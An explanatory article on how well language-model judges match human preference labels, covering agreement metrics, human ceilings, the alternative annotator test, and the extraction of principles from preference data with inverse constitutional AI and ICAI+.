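# Steering model judges toward human labels with principles extracted from preference data

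## What is a model judge, and what would closing its gap with human annotators mean?

Developers of chat assistants often need to know which of two answers is better, and the oldest way to find out is to ask people. An annotator (here always a human) reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. The prompt, answers and label together form a preference pair. Developers train models on large collections of these pairs, often by first training a reward model to predict the labels. They also rank finished models by how often annotators prefer their answers.

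A model judge is a language model that compares answers in place of human annotators, whose labels are slow and expensive to collect. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) paid people $20 to judge 20 questions. Their 58 annotators, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. The team also gave GPT-4, then the leading model, a question with two answers and asked it for a short explanation and a verdict.

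Model judges have biases. When Zheng and colleagues showed near-identical answers in both orders, GPT-4 gave the same verdict 65% of the time and Claude-v1 only 24%. In 91% of cases, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 also preferred answers that GPT-4 had padded with rephrased duplicates. These models date from 2023, but default judges of any age have another problem. A default judge is asked for the better answer without being given anything derived from the human labels at hand, so it applies the same preferences to every dataset, whatever that dataset's annotators cared about. A developer who tunes an assistant against such a judge is therefore optimizing for the judge's preferences, which may differ from the annotators'.

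One way to change what a judge prefers is to write down what it should reward. *Constitutional AI* (2022) introduced this practice for training. People write a short list of principles, called the constitution, and a model uses them to give the feedback that would otherwise come from annotators. The researchers used this method to train a relatively harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. They wanted to let AI systems help supervise other AI systems, stop the assistant from dodging sensitive requests, make the rules governing its behaviour visible, and avoid collecting new labels each time the objective changed.

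In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) reverse the process by inferring a constitution from existing labels. They search for a list of at most n principles that maximises the agreement between those labels and the labels a model judge gives when it follows the list. This agreement is usually called reconstruction accuracy. A judge that receives principles, a rubric or examples derived from human labels is a steered judge.

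Whether steering is worthwhile depends on how much closer a steered judge comes to the human labels than the default judge does. It also depends on what else the judge picks up from those labels, since annotators sometimes favour an assertive answer over a true one. Measuring the gain requires a yardstick, and the obvious ones mislead in several ways.

### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement, p, is the share of pairs on which the judge and the annotator choose the same answer. It means little without the score that guessing would earn. With two options a random judge gets 50%; with a third option, "tie", it gets 33%. Cohen's kappa takes guessing into account:

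κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

Here e is the agreement two labellers would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label. If either of them picks "first answer" exactly half the time, e is one half whatever the other does, and the formula becomes κ = 2p − 1. Agreement of 72.6% then gives a kappa of 0.45, and a coin toss gives zero. Experimenters can usually meet this condition by shuffling which answer comes first.

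Raw agreement is a poor guide to chance-corrected agreement when one label is much more common than the others. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators checked whether steps of legal reasoning occurred in texts about European Court of Human Rights cases. They agreed on 97% of items, but their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.14. Two people who each answered "yes" 98% of the time would agree on about 96% of items even if they hadn't read them, so 97% is barely better than chance. Pairwise comparisons have the same problem when the label is "model A wins" instead of "first answer wins". *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) warns that kappa can then be low despite fairly high raw agreement, because one model wins most of the samples.

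### The human ceiling

Annotators disagree with one another, so a judge cannot match them all. The human ceiling is the agreement between annotators on the same items. MT-Bench is the standard reference, and its first-turn figures look like this:

| Who is compared | Ties included | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Two random verdicts | 33% | 50% |
| Two annotators | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and an annotator | 66% | 85% |
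| Majority of annotators and an annotator | 81% | 90% |

GPT-4 agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other. Zheng and colleagues explain this with an example in which three annotators vote A, A and B on one question. Only one of the three possible pairs of annotators agrees, so human agreement is one third, but a judge that picks A matches two of the three people. A judge that always sides with the majority can therefore exceed the agreement between annotators without knowing anything they don't. Zheng and colleagues therefore treat the agreement between the majority vote and individual annotators as the upper bound, and GPT-4 was still five points below it.

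The 90% bound is also somewhat questionable because the majority includes the vote being compared with it. Suppose each question has exactly two votes. When they agree (probability q), the majority matches both, and when they split, the paper's rule counts half a match. The bound is then q + (1 − q)/2, which gives 90.5% for q = 81% and 81.5% for q = 63%. These match the reported figures, allowing for rounding, so the bound may mostly reflect how few people voted on each question.

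A cleaner way to estimate the limit is to imagine an unlimited number of annotators. If a share θ of them favours the more popular answer, two random annotators agree with probability θ² + (1 − θ)², while the best possible judge matches a random annotator with probability θ. If θ is the same for every question, 81% agreement between pairs of annotators implies a θ of about 89%. If annotators are instead unanimous on some questions and evenly split on the rest, the best judge reaches only 81%. The limit on MT-Bench therefore lies between 81% and 89%, and GPT-4's 85% is in the middle of that range.

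A ceiling also depends on which labels the judge has to match. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who compared the persuasiveness of arguments agreed with each other 56% of the time, yet a model judge matched their majority vote 72% of the time. A majority vote averages out individual noise, so it is easier to match than one person's vote. The effect can be large. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), a single human rater of second-language speech correlates 0.62 with the consensus, against a theoretical maximum of 0.99. However, majority votes can tie. Findeis and colleagues merged the votes of four annotators per pair and broke ties at random, so no judge can do better than chance on an evenly split pair.

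A ceiling measured on one dataset doesn't apply to another either. *MindTailor* (2026), which concerns emotional-support chatbots, still uses MT-Bench's 63% and 81% as its reference points, although there is no reason to think that people disagree about emotional-support replies as often as graduate students disagreed about chat answers in 2023.

### The share of the gap closed

Call the default judge's agreement d, the steered judge's s and the human ceiling h. The share of the gap closed is

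(s − d) / (h − d)

If a default judge agrees with human labels 65% of the time, a steered judge agrees 68% of the time, and the ceiling is 80%, then steering has gained 3 of a possible 15 points, or one fifth of the gap. With balanced labels, the fraction is the same in kappa, where the three values become 0.30, 0.36 and 0.60.

The fraction of the gap closed depends heavily on the human ceiling. If the ceiling is 89%, the same 3 points close only one eighth of the gap. The ratio is meaningless if the default judge already matches the ceiling, and its denominator is negative on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 is at 85% and pairs of annotators are at 81%. Steering can also have almost nothing to gain on newer benchmarks. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, six annotators checked a judge's labels. The judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71,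 which is within 0.05 of the annotators' kappa with one another.

Sampling noise also limits these claims. The standard error of an agreement rate p measured on n pairs is √(p(1 − p)/n). In their main experiment with human labels, Findeis and colleagues tested on 65 unseen pairs per run. At an accuracy near 70%, the standard error is about 5.7 points, so a 95% interval extends roughly 11 points either way, much more than a 3-point gain.

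Comparing both judges on the same pairs helps somewhat, because only the pairs on which exactly one judge is right affect the difference between their scores. If those make up 15% of the total, the standard error of the difference is about 4.8 points on 65 pairs, and it would take about 660 pairs for a 3-point gain to be two standard errors above zero. Repeating the experiment with new random splits, as Findeis and colleagues did six times, also reduces the noise, but less than using six new datasets would, because the splits all draw on the same 648 pairs. The ceiling is uncertain too. MT-Bench's 81% is based on 479 votes, so its standard error is about 1.8 points even if every vote is independent.

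### A stricter criterion: the alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure that gives a yes-or-no answer to whether a model judge is good enough to stand in for a person, a question that average agreement does not settle.

1. Have at least three annotators label the same random sample, usually 50 to 100 items, and run the judge on those items.
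2. Set one annotator aside. On each item, work out what share of the remaining annotators the judge matches, and what share the absent annotator matches.
3. Compute J, the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the absent annotator, and H, the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the judge. Items on which they draw count toward both.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether J is significantly larger than H − ε. The margin ε credits the judge for being cheap. The recommended values are 0.2 against experts, 0.15 against skilled annotators and 0.1 against crowd workers.
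5. Repeat this for every annotator and correct the p-values for multiple testing.
6. Pass the judge if it beats at least half of the annotators. With three annotators, that means two of them.

In the earlier example, the votes are A, A and B, and the judge's label is A. If the dissenter is set aside, the judge matches both remaining annotators and the dissenter matches neither, so the judge wins the item. If one of the A voters is set aside, the judge and that voter each match one of the two remaining annotators, so the item is a draw. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, a judge that always gives the majority vote reaches the maximum, J = 1, against every annotator.

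Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. None of the six beat even one annotator on MT-Bench, the benchmark on which Zheng and colleagues had reported parity between GPT-4 and people. GPT-4o failed there despite matching the majority label 68% of the time and having an average J of 0.77. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Calderon and colleagues kept ties as a third label and had only three experts, with about 82 items each. Still, they found that with ε at 0.1 the best model failed at any number of items. On a summary-rating dataset that every model had failed, adding four labelled examples to the prompt allowed two judges to pass. Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, had found that examples made GPT-4 more consistent but no closer to human judgments.

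The test requires strong evidence, but its margin, ε, allows a judge to pass at 0.2 even if it is somewhat worse than the person it is compared with. In the paper's simulations, a judge exactly as error-prone as the annotators passed at 0.2 with fewer than 50 items, but not at margins below 0.1. Across the real datasets, nearly every model passed once ε exceeded 0.3, and nearly every model failed below 0.05. Anyone reporting a pass should therefore also report the margin and how well the annotators agreed. When annotators disagree, the comparisons are noisy and the judge usually fails, which Calderon and colleagues consider a useful warning about the labels. But they also caution that a researcher could deliberately recruit weak annotators to make a judge look good. A steering method can add a few points of average agreement without changing whether the judge passes.

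### Judges do best where people agree

In several results from 2026, model judges agreed with people more often when people agreed with each other. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, had five annotators rate each model-written turn of a dialogue against a human-written one. A judge that answered yes or no matched the winning label 75.5% of the time when only two annotators chose it, 80% when three or four did, and 93% when all five did. Part of this increase would occur with any judge, because a label that wins two of five votes is close to arbitrary and nobody could predict it well.

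Two smaller validation studies fit the pattern, though one includes an exception. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), judges reached kappas of 0.75 and 0.86 with human labels on two criteria but only 0.48 on a third, where the annotators also agreed less with each other. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users push back, used Llama 3.3 70B as its judge. On items where both annotators agreed, the judge matched them in 84% to 96% of cases for most labels. For one label with four categories, it matched them in only 44.9% of cases despite their agreement, rising to 85.2% once the researchers merged the categories into two.

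A model judge can disagree with human annotators even when the annotators agree with one another. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) tested two small models that run on local hardware against nine annotators, who scored 300 answers from 0 to 100. The annotators' scores correlated 0.967 with one another on average, but LLaMA-3-8B's scores correlated only 0.275 with the human mean, and Qwen2.5-7B's 0.340. Both models scored answers higher than the annotators did, LLaMA by 23 points. LLaMA gave the same score on three repeated runs for 97.3% of the answers, so neither random variation in its scores nor disagreement among the annotators explains the gap. That leaves a systematic difference in how the judge and the annotators value answers, which is the only kind of gap that better instructions could close.

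## How are principles extracted from human preference data?

Findeis and colleagues write the task of inverse constitutional AI, or ICAI, as an optimisation problem:

arg max_c agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), subject to |c| ≤ n

Here p_o are the original labels, p_M(c) are the labels that a language model M gives when it judges by the constitution c, and |c| is the number of principles. Without the limit n, a constitution could hold a separate rule for every pair and reproduce all the labels, but a reader would learn nothing from it. Because the formula includes M, the best constitution for one model may not be the best for another.

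Solving this problem exactly is infeasible because the candidates are all possible short lists of English sentences, and M has to judge every pair again to score each list. ICAI instead borrows a shortcut from older rule-learning methods, which write many candidate rules, measure each one against the data and keep the best. It therefore scores principles one at a time, although the objective scores the whole list. Findeis and colleagues put the model fees for one run of their main experiment with human labels at about $2.20.

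### The five steps

As an invented example, suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. One response is "Three to four days, in a sealed container." A longer one gives the same figure, adds that it depends on how fast the rice cooled, describes what spoiled rice looks like and recommends reheating it until it steams. The annotator prefers the longer response. In this example, the pair is one of 65 training pairs, the number Findeis and colleagues used.

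Step 1 generates candidate principles. ICAI shows a language model one pair and the annotator's choice, then asks for the most likely rules behind that choice. Each rule must have ten words or fewer and begin with "Select the response that". By default, the model sees every pair twice, once with a neutral prompt and once with a prompt that falsely describes the annotators as looking for bad answers and requests rules that select something bad. Findeis and colleagues added the second prompt because a single prompt rarely produced rules about both good and bad traits. For example, if annotators reward padding, a model given only the neutral prompt may produce only flattering rules about thoroughness.

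For the rice pair, the neutral prompt might produce "gives more detail", "warns about possible risks" and "explains how to spot spoiled food". The other prompt might produce "is needlessly long", "adds advice nobody requested" and "hedges instead of answering directly".

Step 2 clusters the candidates. At six rules per pair, 65 pairs yield 390 candidates, many of them near-copies. ICAI converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that places sentences with similar meanings close together. It then uses the k-means algorithm to sort the embeddings into k groups. For example, it groups "gives more detail" with "is more thorough", which came from another pair, and "adds advice nobody requested" with "is needlessly long". The value of k determines how many principles ICAI will test, and therefore much of the cost. Findeis and colleagues advise against setting it too low, because good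 principles may then go untested.

Step 3 keeps one random principle from each cluster. In this example, it keeps "is more thorough" and "is needlessly long" and drops the two principles clustered with them. The other three candidates from the rice pair were alone in their clusters, so it keeps them too.

Step 4 tests the survivors on all 65 pairs, this time with the labels hidden. The model reads a pair along with a batch of principles and, for each principle, names the answer it favours or marks it as not relevant. Batching saves money, but one vote could influence the next. Findeis and colleagues expected that effect to be small for comparisons and did not measure it separately. ICAI then compares the votes with the annotators' labels. In the invented example the counts are:

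| Select the response that… | Right | Wrong | Not relevant | Coverage | Accuracy | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is more thorough | 36 | 22 | 7 | 89% | 62% | +14 |
| is needlessly long | 30 | 22 | 13 | 80% | 58% | +8 |
| warns about possible risks | 9 | 4 | 52 | 20% | 69% | +5 |
| explains how to spot spoiled food | 1 | 0 | 64 | 2% | 100% | +1 |
| hedges instead of answering directly | 7 | 12 | 46 | 29% | 37% | −5 |

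Coverage is the share of pairs that a principle applies to, and accuracy is the share of those pairs where it points to the answer the annotator chose.

In step 5, ICAI removes principles that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs, so the rule about spoiled food is dropped even though it was never wrong. It also removes principles that make label predictions worse, such as the one about hedging. It ranks the rest, including candidates from the other 64 pairs, by right minus wrong votes and keeps the top n, which is five in most of the experiments. If "is more thorough" ranks first, "is needlessly long" fourth, and "warns about possible risks" seventh, the first two are kept and the third is dropped. Because paraphrases of a strong principle score about as well as the original, an optional step clusters the top candidates again and keeps the best one from each cluster.

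The ranking favours broad principles. On N pairs, a principle with coverage c and accuracy a scores N × c × (2a − 1), so one that covers 90% of pairs with 60% accuracy ties with one that covers 20% with 95% accuracy. That makes sense for a list of five principles, but precise rules for particular kinds of question tend to rank low.

Small samples also let bad principles look good by chance. A worthless principle that is right half the time and applies to 58 pairs has about a 4% chance of scoring +14 or better. If ICAI tests a hundred such principles, about four will look as good as the winner in the table. The 10% threshold offers some protection, since very narrow principles are the easiest to get right by luck. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) includes a run of the original algorithm on AlpacaEval, using the 648 cross-annotated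 pairs from the main experiment of Findeis and colleagues. The 30 selected principles had an average accuracy of 88% on the training pairs but 59% on the test pairs. Most were narrow, and the median principle applied to fewer than 1% of the training pairs.

### What each step contributes

Findeis and colleagues removed or changed parts of the algorithm and measured agreement on four datasets. Three were synthetic sets of 30 pairs, with ten pairs for each of three known rules. The "orthogonal" set follows rules on which models should have no strong opinion, such as preferring cats to dogs or lemon ice cream to raspberry. The "aligned" set rewards truthful, helpful and polite answers, and the "unaligned" set flips those labels. The fourth dataset used AlpacaEval's human labels, also flipped, so a judge could only do well by following the constitution against its own preferences. GPT-3.5-Turbo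 ran the synthetic experiments and GPT-4o the one on AlpacaEval. These are the average agreement rates over six runs:

| Dataset | Full algorithm | Single neutral prompt | Five pairs per prompt | No deduplication | No testing or filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 86.7% | 82.2% | 83.3% | 80.0% | 51.7% |
| Aligned | 92.2% | 89.4% | 98.3% | 93.9% | 69.4% |
| Unaligned | 84.4% | 62.8% | 69.4% | 83.9% | 31.1% |
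| AlpacaEval, flipped | 66.4% | 65.9% | 72.1% | 70.0% | 40.8% |

The testing and filtering steps matter most. When Findeis and colleagues replaced them with a random draw from the clustered principles, agreement fell to about chance on the orthogonal set and to 40.8% on flipped AlpacaEval. GPT-4o agrees with those flipped labels about 27% of the time without any constitution, so the untested principles only partly overrode its own preferences. The drop is more than four standard errors on every dataset except the aligned one, while none of the other changes in the table reaches two.

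The results on deduplication are mixed. Without it, agreement fell on the orthogonal set, barely moved on the unaligned set and rose slightly on the other two. (The paper's discussion reports a gain on the orthogonal set and a loss on the aligned one, which contradicts its own table.) Findeis and colleagues suspect that repetition helps when a judge tends not to follow a principle, because several versions of the same rule may push the model into an opposite persona that it then applies to every pair. That is plausible, but the data are too noisy to support it. Without deduplication, the runs on the orthogonal set had a standard deviation of 17 points. The researchers still recommend removing duplicates in most cases, mainly because it saves money and makes the list easier to read.

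Generating principles with only the neutral prompt reduced agreement most on the unaligned set, from 84.4% to 62.8%. The standard deviation there was 31 points, so some runs probably failed completely while others did fine. The drop fits the reason for having two prompts. When the labels are flipped, the correct rules all describe bad traits, such as a lack of enthusiasm, and GPT-3.5-Turbo struggled to propose such rules unless the prompt told it to. Showing the model five pairs at once and asking for ten rules helped on two datasets and hurt on the other two.

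The length of the list also matters. On the orthogonal data, constitutions of one, three, five and ten principles reached 52.2%, 75.0%, 86.7% and 90.0%. One perfect principle would reach 67% by settling ten of the 30 pairs and guessing on the rest, and three would reach 100%. The algorithm falls well short of both figures, so it doesn't reliably find one good principle for each underlying rule, and a longer list compensates for that. Gains shrink after five principles, but this data has exactly three rules, and Findeis and colleagues scored the constitutions on the same 30 pairs they had extracted them from. On three sets of human preferences, Clifford and colleagues settled on 30 principles after finding that a simple majority vote of the principles improved little beyond 20 to 30.

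The paper describes the colour rule in the orthogonal set as "prefer green over blue", but the best constitution for that set includes two principles that favour blue. The best run reproduced 29 of the 30 labels, which would be hard to explain if the labels had favoured green in ten of the pairs. The labels probably favoured blue, in which case ICAI recovered the rule that was in the data rather than the one the researchers thought it contained.

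### Kostolansky's version: clustering the pairs first

Kostolansky (2024) independently introduced the same problem under the same name, *Inverse Constitutional AI*, in an MIT master's thesis. He clustered the preference pairs before writing the principles, hoping that pairs with the same underlying principle would end up in the same cluster and that a model could then infer the principle from a few examples.

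He tried two ways of embedding a pair. In the first, he embedded a single text that contained the conversation and both answers, with the chosen one marked. In the second, he embedded each answer separately, along with the conversation, and subtracted the rejected answer's vector from the chosen one's, hoping the difference would point in the direction of the preference. He then sorted the pairs into 2, 10 or 20 clusters. GPT-4 Turbo wrote principles for each cluster from ten of its pairs, and GPT-3.5 Turbo applied them to 30 other pairs from the same cluster.

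On 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data, the principles matched the annotators' choices 51.7% to 68.3% of the time on average, depending on the configuration. The best single cluster reached 83.3%. Each check used only 30 pairs, so a principle with a true accuracy of 67% would have a standard error of almost nine points, and the best score among ten clusters could be luck. Kostolansky attributed the high scores to clusters whose topic happened to suit a single rule.

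Kostolansky's thesis also lacks the reconstruction test central to the formulation by Findeis and colleagues. He checked each principle only within its own cluster and never measured how many labels across the dataset a judge could reproduce when given the complete constitution, so his results are not directly comparable with theirs.

The clusters grouped pairs by topic, whatever the annotators had been rewarding, and Kostolansky concluded that his approach had failed to extract a constitution. He also tested it with known principles by having a model relabel 10,000 pairs, half by a rule about harmlessness and half by a rule about helpfulness. The clusters did not separate the two rules, and nearly every cluster contained about equal shares of both. One of his ideas for future work was a "bottom-up" order, in which a model writes a principle for each pair before clustering. Findeis and colleagues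 used this order, although they doubt that more attention to clustering would produce more representative principles.

### ICAI+: filtering early and rewriting

ICAI keeps or discards the principles the model drafts in step 1 but never edits them, so the quality of the final list depends on the first draft. Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, found that many drafts were useless beyond the pair they came from, including one that rewarded interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. Step 3 picks a principle at random from each cluster, so such a rule can also displace a better one. Henneking and Beger changed the prompt to ask for more general rules and kept the principle closest to the centre of each cluster.

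Clifford and colleagues, whose team includes two of the original ICAI researchers, went further in June 2026 with a version called ICAI+. It replaces the discovery stage with a loop:

1. Set aside 100 labelled training pairs for calibration.
2. Generate a pool of candidate principles from sampled pairs, as in ICAI.
3. Apply each candidate to the calibration pairs one by one, and update its coverage and accuracy after every vote.
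4. Discard a candidate early if it looks poor. In most runs this meant coverage below 2% after more than 50 pairs, or accuracy below 55% after more than four relevant votes.
5. If a candidate's accuracy lies between 55% and 65%, collect some pairs on which it succeeds and some on which it fails. Ask the model to rewrite it so that it corrects the failures and keeps the successes, then return the new version to the pool.
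6. Accept the principles that remain, and repeat until there are 50.

Early filtering saves money on poor candidates, but the accuracy rule is strict. A principle that is right 65% of the time has roughly a 24% chance of getting at most two of its first five votes right, in which case the algorithm would discard it. This is tolerable if candidates are cheap to replace. ICAI+ used about 2,000 model calls per run to discover principles, compared with about 100 for ICAI, but halved voting calls from 10,000 to 5,000.

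Rewriting adds many exceptions to the principles. On AlpacaEval, the original ICAI algorithm's list includes rules that reward bullet points, more specific hashtags and the absence of unnecessary spacing. In the ICAI+ list, one principle rewards concrete feature details except when the prompt calls for brevity, and another rewards complete essential information unless excessive detail obscures accuracy. The ICAI+ principles also apply more widely. Across 18 combinations of dataset and model, the selected principles covered 9% to 75% of test pairs on average, compared with 7% to 32% under ICAI.

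To separate the effect of rewriting from that of filtering, Clifford and colleagues compared rewritten principles with principles that had passed the filter in their original wording. Majority votes of ten principles reproduced significantly more labels with the rewritten ones. This is a fairly strong result, because the rewritten principles began as the mediocre candidates. Still, the gain with a model judge was only about one percentage point overall. The exceptions may be part of the reason, since a judge still has to decide when detail becomes "excessive" without guidance from the principle.

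Clifford and colleagues also replaced ICAI's ranking by right minus wrong votes, because it gave them repetitive lists. This was especially true with ICAI+, where most of the top ten principles were variations on accurate and specific detail. They instead built the list step by step, each time adding the principle that most improved a majority vote on the training pairs. This favors principles that correct the mistakes of those already on the list, which is closer to the original objective. The new lists were more varied but performed about the same on test pairs as the repetitive ones.

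### Why a constitution that predicts labels may not explain them

In the rice example, suppose the annotator had once been ill from eating old rice and chose the long answer for its safety advice. The principle about risks did not make the final list, but the constitution still predicts the label correctly because the answer with the safety advice was also longer and more thorough. Steps 1 to 5 could not reveal the annotator's actual reason, because the model that proposes the principles receives only the texts and the choice, and the test checks only whether the votes match the labels.

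A rule that merely correlates with the annotators' actual criterion can predict their labels almost as well as the criterion itself. Suppose annotators choose the correct answer on 80% of pairs, and the correct answer is also the longer one on 90% of pairs, with the exceptions unrelated to the annotators' lapses. Length then matches the labels 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time, although nobody used it. On 65 pairs, correctness and length would disagree on only six or seven, too few to show which one the annotators used. More pairs of the same kind would eventually show that correctness predicts the labels better, but only if correctness is among the candidate principles. Pairs that set short correct answers against long wrong ones would show it much sooner.

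Findeis and colleagues write that they do not show causality, and their software displays a warning with every constitution it generates. Their results contain a likely example of a principle that correlates with preferences without causing them. With the unflipped AlpacaEval labels, principles that favour verbose or redundant answers appeared in the constitutions of three of six runs, and "includes redundant information" came first in the best one. They doubt that annotators consciously looked for redundancy. More probably, the answers people preferred for other reasons also tended to be repetitive.

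Several constitutions can also fit the same labels equally well. Findeis and colleagues compare this to the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's name for cases in which very different models predict the same data about as accurately. Kostolansky had found a simple form of it in his relabelled data. When the harmless answer in a pair is also the helpful one, both rules produce the same label, and no algorithm can tell from that pair which rule was used. He pointed out that two people with different principles can likewise agree on a choice.

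Clifford and colleagues ran the original algorithm with two models on PRISM, a dataset in which a diverse group of annotators compared models in conversations, many of them about values and controversial topics. The top principles from DeepSeek v3.1 reward attention to relationships, understanding of the user's concern and faithful portrayal of a character. Those from GPT-4o-mini reward inviting the user to elaborate, practical advice on cash flow and regular maintenance. On unseen pairs, the two constitutions reproduced 65.7% and 66.0% of the labels.

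Clifford and colleagues picked these two runs because their scores were so close, so the example shows that such ties happen, not how often. The tie also has a less interesting explanation. A principle about cash flow can't apply to many conversations, and when no principle applies, the judge falls back on its own preferences. Those preferences therefore probably account for part of the 66%, and would do so with either list.

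Whether annotators actually followed a principle matters more for some uses than for others. Someone who only wants to label more pairs of the same kind can use a proxy such as length, since it predicts the labels either way. But a judge that has learned to reward redundancy from one set of models will keep rewarding it in a new model whose long answers are worse. For someone looking for bias, a bad principle that fits the labels is worrying even if no annotator intended it, because a reward model trained on the same pairs could learn the same rule without anyone noticing. Findeis and colleagues warn against treating a constitution with no bad principles as proof that the dataset is unbiased, since the algorithm returns only a few of the many lists that would fit, and a bias that affects a small share of the pairs is unlikely to reach the top five.

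## How does a judge turn a list of principles into a verdict?

A constitution lists what to reward, but it has no rule for choosing an answer when its principles conflict or when none of them applies. The executor is whatever supplies that rule, such as a formula that counts votes or a language model that reads the whole list and picks an answer. ICAI and most similar methods use a prompted model, so a reader cannot tell from the constitution how the model will settle a conflict.

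### One pair, three executors

Suppose ICAI had kept three principles from the invented example with 65 training pairs: "is more thorough" (right on 36 pairs, wrong on 22), "is needlessly long" (30 right, 22 wrong) and "warns about possible risks" (9 right, 4 wrong). A new user asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with a cold remedy. Answer A explains in four paragraphs how the two drugs work and how to space the doses. Answer B warns in two sentences that some cold remedies already contain ibuprofen, so the user could take a double dose. The first two principles favour A, and the third favours B.

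A majority vote chooses A, two to one. A priority vote uses only the applicable principle with the highest accuracy on the training pairs. Here that is the principle about risks, at 69%, so the verdict is B. A prompted model receives the three principles and the two answers, without the counts or any ranking. It might choose B because a double dose is the most serious issue, or A because more of the principles favour it. Clifford and colleagues prompted the model to answer with only the letter "A" or "B", so its output doesn't show its reasons.

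Weighting the principles by their training counts doesn't produce a clear winner either. If the principles made independent errors, their odds would multiply, giving 36/22 × 30/22, or about 2.23 to 1, for A, compared with 9/4, or 2.25 to 1, for B. Longer answers also tend to be more thorough, so A's two votes partly count the same quality twice, which favors B. But the principle about risks is based on only 13 pairs, so its 69% could easily be luck.

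If the user had asked for a limerick instead, perhaps none of the three principles would apply, and a majority vote would be tied at zero. Clifford and colleagues give ties to the first answer, which is no better than chance. A prompted model would still have to give a verdict, based only on its own preferences.

### How often do principles conflict?

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, sorted preference pairs into three groups. A pair shows consensus if at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other, conflict if two principles favour different answers, and indifference if no principle favours either. GPT-4o applied 21 general principles, one at a time, to the test pairs of two safety datasets, and the principles conflicted on 15% to 20% of the pairs. Conflict would probably be more common with an extracted constitution. Buyl and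 colleagues point out that adding principles reduces indifference but tends to create conflict, and thirty principles that each applied to half the pairs would rarely all favour the same answer.

For pairs of responses where principles conflicted, Buyl and colleagues counted how often the human annotators sided with each principle over each of the others. They turned the counts into a ranking with a method like the Elo ratings used in chess. In Anthropic's harmlessness data, the annotators gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Being helpful ranked low, and the annotators didn't side with any principle every time.

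The researchers then ranked the principles by the choices of three models from 2024, and measured the share of principle pairs that a model and the annotators put in opposite orders. Unrelated rankings would differ on about half. On the harmlessness data, GPT-4o differed from the annotators on 35% of pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 37% and DeepSeek-V3 on 53%. On the other dataset, the three models differed on 16% to 25%. Two reward models that the team had trained on the human labels differed on only 14% and 21% of pairs in the harmlessness data. The labels therefore contain information about which principle should win, but a flat list of principles doesn't give the judge that information. These figures are rough, with standard errors of about 3 to 7 points, and they rely on GPT-4o's classification of which answer each principle favours.

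### Same principles, different executors

Clifford and colleagues split the process among a discoverer model that writes the principles, a vote-casting model that applies each one to every pair, and an executor that produces a verdict. They varied only the executor to test its effect.

The team used AlpacaEval (128 test pairs), Chatbot Arena (400) and PRISM (400). They ran six models on each: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1. For each of the 18 combinations, they selected 30 principles from ICAI and another 30 from ICAI+, which filters out weak candidates early and rewrites mediocre ones. Besides the three executors in the ibuprofen example, they trained a decision tree and LightGBM, a method that adds up many small trees, to predict the labels from the votes. These are the averages on test pairs:

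| Executor | Accuracy, ICAI | Accuracy, ICAI+ | Same verdict as prompted model, ICAI | Same verdict as prompted model, ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| LightGBM | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

With ICAI principles, the prompted model beat the majority vote in 17 of the 18 combinations and tied in the other, so its lead is unlikely to be noise. With ICAI+ principles, it won 11 and lost 7, and its average lead of 0.9 points is well within the error bars.

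Better principles mostly helped the vote-counting formulas. Majority vote gained 3.9 points from ICAI+, while the prompted model gained one point. That point came almost entirely from AlpacaEval, where the prompted model gained about three points. Its accuracy barely changed on Chatbot Arena and fell slightly on PRISM. AlpacaEval has the smallest test set, with 128 pairs, and a single accuracy measured on that many pairs has a standard error of about four points.

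With ICAI principles, the prompted model and the majority vote gave different verdicts on 26.6% of the test pairs. Each pair has only two possible answers, so exactly one method matched the annotator whenever they disagreed. Their accuracies imply that the prompted model was right on about 57% of these disputed pairs. When the two methods agreed, they were right about 67% of the time. Agreement is therefore a weak sign that a verdict is correct, though it does show that the verdict doesn't depend on which method combined the principles.

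With ICAI+ principles, the formulas' accuracies all lie between 62.3% and 64.6%. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) found similarly small differences for rubrics. Its experiment kept the verdict on each criterion fixed and changed only how those verdicts were weighted or grouped into a hierarchy, and no method gave a consistent improvement. Despite their similar accuracies, majority vote and priority vote disagreed on 14% of the pairs with ICAI+ principles. The choice of formula may therefore matter little to a developer who only wants a good average, but it matters to anyone who wants to explain why a particular answer won.

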